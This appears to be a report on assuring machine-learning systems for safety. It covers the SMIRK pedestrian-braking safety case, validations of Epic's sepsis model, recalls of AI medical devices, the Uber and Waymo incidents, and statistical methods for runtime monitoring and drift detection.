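SMIRK's main safety requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Unnecessary hard braking is dangerous because the car may be hit from behind. Radar first finds an object on a collision course. A neural network then examines the camera image for a pedestrian, and a separate check rejects images that look too different from the training data. SMIRK brakes only if the network detects a pedestrian and the image passes this check.

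The researchers followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case in stages, from requirements and data to training, verification and deployment. They turned the general requirement into numerical ones for the network, including these:

- It must detect at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres.
- It must miss no more than 7% of those within 50 metres.
- False detections must occur in no more than 0.1% of images.
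- In 99% of sequences of five images, it must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image.

The last requirement deals with the clustering that makes single-image scores misleading, and it is stricter than the first two. Suppose a detector misses 7% of images and its misses are independent. It will miss at least two images in about 4% of five-image sequences, but the requirement allows only 1%. To pass, it would need a miss rate no higher than about 3.3%. If its misses always filled whole sequences, the rate could be no higher than 1%. A team that tested only the 93% requirement could approve a detector that fails the safety case.

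The limit on false detections also depends on the rest of the system. At ten images a second, an error rate of 0.1% would produce 36 false detections an hour, and each could trigger the brakes if the system relied on the camera alone. If radar must first find an object on a collision course, most of those false detections could not trigger the brakes. This is one reason a safety case has to cover the design around the network as well as the network itself.

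Borg and colleagues limited the claim to what they call a minimalistic operational design domain, so the case does not support using SMIRK on a public road. That would require a new argument that simulated images represent real ones, along with new data and tests for crowds, bad weather and pedestrians partly hidden by parked cars. The published case is useful mainly because its assumptions are specific enough for others to challenge.

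### The case for and against process standards

Process standards can be criticised for requiring evidence that no method can yet provide. EASA's own paper and MLEAP support this criticism for generalisation bounds on deep networks. Proofs of robustness cover only small regions, and no established tool can show that a set of street pictures is complete. A developer could produce a document for every objective and still not know how often the model will fail in operation.

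Developers may also choose a method because it produces acceptable paperwork. An assessor who checked only that the LM-08 variance figure was below the agreed limit would learn nothing about the model's errors on new inputs.

One argument for process standards is that aviation authorities do not normally require a measured failure rate for conventional software either. Instead, they require more rigorous development when a failure would do more harm. Many of the faults described in earlier sections also came from poor procedure, such as putting related examples in both the training and test data, using the test set to choose a model, or testing a defence with attacks too weak to expose its flaws. Developers can address such faults without any advance in theory by using independent data sets, agreeing limits before training and repeating tests on the final hardware.

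Engineers can read the code of conventional software and explain why it meets a requirement, but this is much harder with a neural network's millions of weights. Following a careful process is therefore weaker evidence that a large network meets its requirements than it is for an ordinary program, and developers need more direct testing to make up the difference.

An objective nobody can fully meet can still be useful if it affects the design. EASA's framework includes safety risk mitigation for uncertainty that assurance cannot remove. A team that cannot bound the error of a runway detector could use the detector only to alert the pilot to a possible obstacle, and keep the existing checks for a clear runway. The danger is greater if the team records the missing bound as an open item and lets the detector replace those checks anyway.

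## What happens when the models are in use

Field evidence shows how a model performs with real inputs and real users, and whether its performance changes over time. Even a good external test misses problems such as nurses who have stopped reading the alerts or a laboratory that starts reporting blood results an hour later. But field reports rarely identify the cause of a failure. If a report records only that no alert sounded for a patient with sepsis, readers can't tell whether the model overfitted, a blood result was missing, or the hospital set the alert threshold too high.

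### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case in medicine is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, whose health-records software runs in more than half of US hospitals. The model gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes. After hundreds of hospitals had installed it, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

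Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the researchers measured 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospitalisations. With an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The 843 cases it caught included 183 patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged patients for each one whose treatment the alert might have changed.

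Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model built this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, and doctors sometimes miss it. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

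Epic disputed the findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic said the researchers had chosen a low threshold and had not tuned the model to the hospital, and that the 183 patients were the kind the model was meant to find. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it would also miss more than 67% of cases. It would not change the AUC, which takes every threshold into account. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, because the researchers did not test a tuned version.

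The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study at the same hospitals that examined when the model made its correct predictions. The study covered 77,000 adult patients, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis.

| Predictions included | How often the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the stay | 87% |
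| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Only those before a doctor ordered a blood culture | 53% |

A blood culture is a test for infection that doctors order when they already suspect one. The model had apparently been using signs of that suspicion, such as tests and treatments. Before those signs appeared, it did little better than guessing. This resembles the data leakage described earlier. The information was real and in the patient's record, but it came too late for an alert to help.

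### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it using data from their own past patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated sepsis model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, after each system had tuned it. For each system, they chose the alert score that caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

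| Health system | AUC | Alert score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Alerts to check per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 26 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 21 |

The old model's AUC on the same visits ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new model's was higher at every site. The new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed any sign of recognising sepsis. Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, were close to the independent ones this time.

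The alert score varied so much between hospitals that one could not safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's score of 37 instead of its own 14, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases.

The table also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count them as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there rather than 60%.

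A model's measured performance also depends on how researchers count its predictions. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new model without local tuning on 31,951 hospitalisations near Boston. When they used each patient's highest score, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. When they judged every hour's prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

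The first method overstates the model's performance because it ignores false alarms that occur long before a patient develops sepsis. Patients without sepsis also tend to have much shorter stays, so the model has fewer chances to raise false alarms about them. The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences. Hospitals often mute alerts for several hours to reduce the burden, but when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms led to the muting of later, correct alerts.

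By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Neither study measured whether the alerts saved lives.

### Recalls of medical devices

Recall records cover many more products than these studies, but in much less detail. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) looked up 950 AI devices in the US recall database. Sixty of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, and 43% of those recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all devices that reached the market by the same route. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it "is not able to confirm" the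 study's numbers.

A year later, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported on recalls among the 903 devices whose public summaries Windecker and colleagues had examined.

| Clinical study in the public summary | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| Stated that there was none | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
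| Not addressed | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The threefold difference shrinks when the analysis accounts for other features of the devices. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, Ren and colleagues estimated a 3.7% risk of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not, and the margins of error overlapped almost completely. Hardware made a larger difference. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of software-only products.

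Clinical studies may therefore prevent some recalls, but neither analysis establishes this. A manufacturer that pays for a clinical study may also be more careful in other ways. A widely used device also has more chances to show a fault than one used in a few hospitals, regardless of how either was tested before release.

The recorded causes of AI device recalls can't be used to count how many involved overfitting. *Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) tabulated the causes of 162 recalls. "Software design" accounted for 42%, and manufacturers were still investigating another 23%. The 42 categories include storage and packaging, but none covers overfitting, unrepresentative training data or distribution shift. The recall of a model that had memorised its training images could be recorded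 under "software design", as could a recall for a faulty menu.

Usage problems can also look more or less common depending on which records are studied. Ren and colleagues found reports of usage problems for 12 of their 43 recalled devices, more than for any other type of problem. The recorded cause was "use error" in only two of the 162 recalls Chen and colleagues studied.

Many errors probably never reach these databases, so a low recall rate is weak evidence of a low error rate. According to *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, the US system for monitoring devices after release grew out of one designed for hardware such as stents and hip implants. A broken implant is hard to overlook, but if a model misses a small tumour, nobody may notice for months, and by then the doctors may not connect the delayed diagnosis with the software.

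### The Uber crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car under automated control struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, notes that the road was dry and had street lighting.

The car's system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but "never accurately classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path", according to the report as quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the system changed its classification of her several times. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

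If a system predicts movement partly from an object's class, a change of class can change the predicted path. For example, the system may predict that a stationary object will stay where it is and that a vehicle will follow its lane. A test of detection alone would have recorded more than five seconds of success. Developers would have needed to test classification, tracking and path prediction together, with people crossing where the designers did not expect them.

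The model was only one cause of the crash. The operator, who was supposed to watch the road, was watching a video on her phone. Less than five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars to one person, and Fortune (2019) reports that the unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. One crash can prove that an assumption was dangerous, but not how often the same fault would have caused harm.

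### School buses and a good overall record

US drivers must usually stop when a school bus is loading or unloading children. In September 2025, a news report showed a driverless Waymo taxi going around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, then opened an investigation covering about 2,000 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*.

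By the time Waymo recalled its vehicles in December, Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses since the school year began, according to Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another case in Austin on 12 January, and Talk 1370 reports one on 25 March. The safety researcher Koopman concludes in a commentary, *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, that the recall did not fully fix the fault.

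Even in this case, the driving model is not the only cause. According to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), a remote assistant's mistake allowed the car to pass the bus in January. "Determines" is too strong, because the NTSB describes its findings as preliminary. One assistant's mistake would also not explain all the earlier incidents.

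Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports a total of about two dozen passes by January, none of which involved a collision. Waymo's chief safety officer said he was confident that its cars were safer than human drivers around school buses. Comparing crash rates can't test that claim, because a pass without a collision doesn't count as a failure.

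Crash rates can still support conclusions about harm in general if there are enough crashes to compare. Waymo had reported 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025. At the 2013 injury rate for human drivers that Kalra and Paddock used, driving that far would produce about 131 injuries. If a fleet had 40 injuries over the same distance, its injury rate would be about 69% below the human rate, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 78%. That distance is too short for a similar conclusion about deaths, as the required mileages showed.

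A fair comparison would also cover the same kinds of roads, and only the kinds of crash that are equally likely to appear in both sets of records. National rates for human drivers include motorways, country roads, old cars and drunk drivers, whereas driverless taxis work in selected parts of cities. Drivers may not report a minor crash to the police, while a company that records everything its cars do may report every scrape.

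A fair comparison could still miss a situation that the software handles badly. Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles with far fewer injuries than human drivers and encounters 200 stopped school buses. If it illegally passes 24 of them, it fails in 12% of those encounters, but its average injury rate over all those miles hardly changes. The fault would also affect every car that runs the same software, so the risk would grow with the fleet. Regulators therefore need failure rates for particular situations, along with the numbers of encounters and failures.

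NHTSA opened an investigation on 28 January into a collision near a school in which a Waymo autonomous vehicle struck and injured a child (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The collision alone doesn't show whether a careful human driver would have avoided the child.

### How a monitor scores unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor can warn of a possible failure before anyone is hurt. The simplest kind uses the model's own confidence. A classifier gives each class a score z, and the usual formula, called softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

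p(class k) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

The monitor raises an alarm if the highest probability is below a threshold, such as 0.8.

Confidence scores can fail to flag unfamiliar inputs, which are the ones that matter most. A classifier's probabilities must add up to 1 over the classes it was trained on, so an animal that belongs to none of them still gets one of their labels. Confidence can also rise as an input becomes less like the training data. In a ReLU network without constant terms, multiplying every input by five multiplies every score by five. If the scores for "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" were 2 and 1, this would raise the network's confidence from 73% to 99.3%, although it had learned nothing about such an extreme input. ReLU networks with constant terms behave similarly far from their training data.

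A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a detector gives a probability of 95% to each of 1,000 answers, but only 880 are correct. Developers can correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one number, chosen on validation data, before they are converted to probabilities. Dividing by 1.5 would lower 95% to about 88%. The scaling doesn't change any of the answers.

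A model calibrated on familiar data may not stay calibrated when conditions change. The detector that relied on shadows was right on 98% of sunny pictures and 65% of cloudy ones. Temperature scaling on sunny pictures could make its average confidence 98%. If its confidence stayed the same on cloudy pictures, it would exceed the detector's accuracy by 33 percentage points.

A second method measures how far an input is from the training data, usually by comparing the numbers that the network computes internally. The Mahalanobis distance allows for the way these numbers normally vary together:

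d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of numbers for the new input, μ is the list of their averages in training, and Σ describes how much they vary and how strongly they are correlated. If two numbers each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, then d² is 4.2 for an input with values of 2 and 2, and 80 for one with values of 2 and −2. Neither 2 nor −2 is unusual on its own, but they almost never occur together in the training data.

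Distance is unreliable if the network ignores the feature that has changed. It can also trigger alarms about harmless differences, such as an unusual hat on a pedestrian whom the detector would still have recognised.

A third method runs several models and measures how much they disagree. If five detectors give probabilities of 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.40 and 0.15 that a picture shows a pedestrian, the spread is a warning that none of the first three detectors would have given alone. But running five models takes five times as much computation as running one, and models that share a fault can agree on the wrong answer.

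### A monitor based on safety rules

Engineers can also base a monitor on a safety requirement instead of a score for how unfamiliar an input is. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested such a monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. It checked that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead had a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

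One test included 100 ordinary drives and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector failed without warning in 31 of the difficult drives, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In one case, low sun hid a pedestrian from the detector for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because a person it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area.

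In both failures that the monitor missed, the detector confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor's rule flagged low or unsteady confidence, so it did not catch wrong labels given with steady, high confidence.

The detection rate of 93.5% is based on only 31 failures, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang also used the same safety requirement to build the monitor and to count failures, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor detects dangers the requirement leaves out.

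The 100 ordinary drives produced no false alarms, but the true rate could be as high as 3.6% per drive. At that rate, a taxi making 50 similar trips would have nearly two false alarms a day, and each could trigger sudden braking. The weather and the pedestrians were simulated, so engineers would still need to measure both rates on real roads.

### Detecting drift

A monitor can check each input as it arrives, but a gradual change may be visible only across thousands of inputs. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* distinguishes two kinds of change. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, such as older patients or a new camera. Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the right answer, such as when a hospital adopts a new definition of sepsis.

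Developers can look for covariate shift by comparing recent inputs with a reference sample. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one measurement at a time. It finds the largest difference D between the shares of the two samples that fall below any given value. For two samples of n cases each, the test signals a change at the 5% level if

D > 1.36 √(2/n)

The limit is about 6 percentage points with 1,000 patients in each sample and 0.6 points with 100,000, so with the larger samples the test will detect changes far too small to affect the model. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. The new Epic model uses 66 features, and a hospital that tested each one every day at the 5% level would expect about three false alarms a day even with no drift. A stricter limit for each feature would reduce false alarms but delay the detection of real changes.

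Tests on inputs can't detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same. For that, developers need to know how often the model is still right. If correct labels are slow to arrive, they can estimate accuracy from the model's confidence:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on labelled validation data, say 92%.
2. Find the confidence level that 92% of those cases exceed, say 0.80.
3. In operation, use the share of cases above 0.80 as the estimated accuracy.

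If the share drops to 85%, the developers have reason to investigate. But the method depends on the model becoming less confident when it makes more mistakes, which the shadow detector might not do. Agreement-on-the-Line relies on agreement between models, so it has a similar weakness when the models share a fault.

A small random sample with correct labels is safer. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90%, checking 400 random cases will usually reveal the drop. Measuring how often a model misses sepsis takes many more cases, because if 3.3% of patients have sepsis, a sample of 400 would include only about 13 of them.

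A model's performance can change substantially once it is in use. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* cites an analysis by the news site STAT that found the predictive value of Epic's algorithm dropped significantly over time.

Alerts can distort the labels. Under Sepsis-3, a case counts only if a doctor orders antibiotics and a test for infection. An alert may prompt those orders, which could make the patient count as a sepsis case and the alert count as correct. Wong and colleagues (2026) checked for this and found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed significantly after the new model came into use. They noted that the problem has no standard solution.

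A model can also appear less accurate than it is because clinicians act on its alerts. Suppose it flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. If early treatment prompted by the alerts prevents 20 of those cases, the records will show that only 20% of alerts were correct, instead of 40%. Hospitals can avoid both distortions by running a model silently, as in the study by Tuttle and colleagues, but patients then get no benefit from its alerts.

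### Retraining on failures from the field

Epic's revised model beat the old one on the same patients at all four health systems, which is the clearest evidence here that rebuilding a model after poor results in use can help. However, Epic changed the type of model, the definition of sepsis and the provision for local tuning at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change mattered most. Tuttle and colleagues cite another study in which a locally tuned version had an AUC of 0.84 for individual predictions, compared with 0.62 for the untuned version in their own study. This suggests that tuning helps, but the two studies used different hospitals, and their patients may have differed too.

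The advice to ignore first-hour scores without a blood count applies only to the new model, so a hospital that switched could improve its results overall but lose usable scores for some patients who became septic soon after arrival.

Retraining on alerts from a model in use needs particular care. In the example above, the records would label 20 patients as false alarms although treatment had prevented their sepsis. A new model trained on those records would learn to rate similar patients as low risk. Developers need to record which patients received treatment because of an alert, rather than label them as healthy.

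A fix can also overfit to the failures people have reported. After the Tempe crash, Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This check is necessary but weak, because engineers had studied the crash in detail while changing the software. Replaying the crash is like testing a model on one of its training examples. A better test would use new encounters with different people, clothing, speeds and lighting.

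Yang and Wang's proposed repair has the same weakness. After the two missed failures, they suggested a rule that the detector must never label a pedestrian as a statue. That rule would miss the error if the detector labeled the next pedestrian a mannequin. To apply the rule, the monitor also needs confirmation that the object is a pedestrian. A simulator can supply that information, but a car on the road would need another source, such as a thermal camera.

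Several attempts at a repair may not be enough. School Transportation News' *Investigation into Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continues Following Latest Collision with Student* reports that Waymo's vehicles kept illegally passing school buses in Austin despite multiple attempts to correct the problem. The reported cases may also be unrepresentative, because Austin's school district counted the incidents there and a district that wasn't looking for them might have found none.

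Two dozen incidents are also too few to both guide a repair and test it. If developers studied 16 and held back eight for testing, a perfect result would show only that the failure rate was below about 31%, with 95% confidence. To show a rate below 1%, they would need about 300 independent encounters without a failure, most of which they would have to stage or simulate. They would also have to repeat the old tests and add new ones for similar-looking vehicles, because a car that had learned to stop for anything large and yellow with flashing lights might halt behind a roadworks lorry on a motorway, where the driver behind would not expect it.
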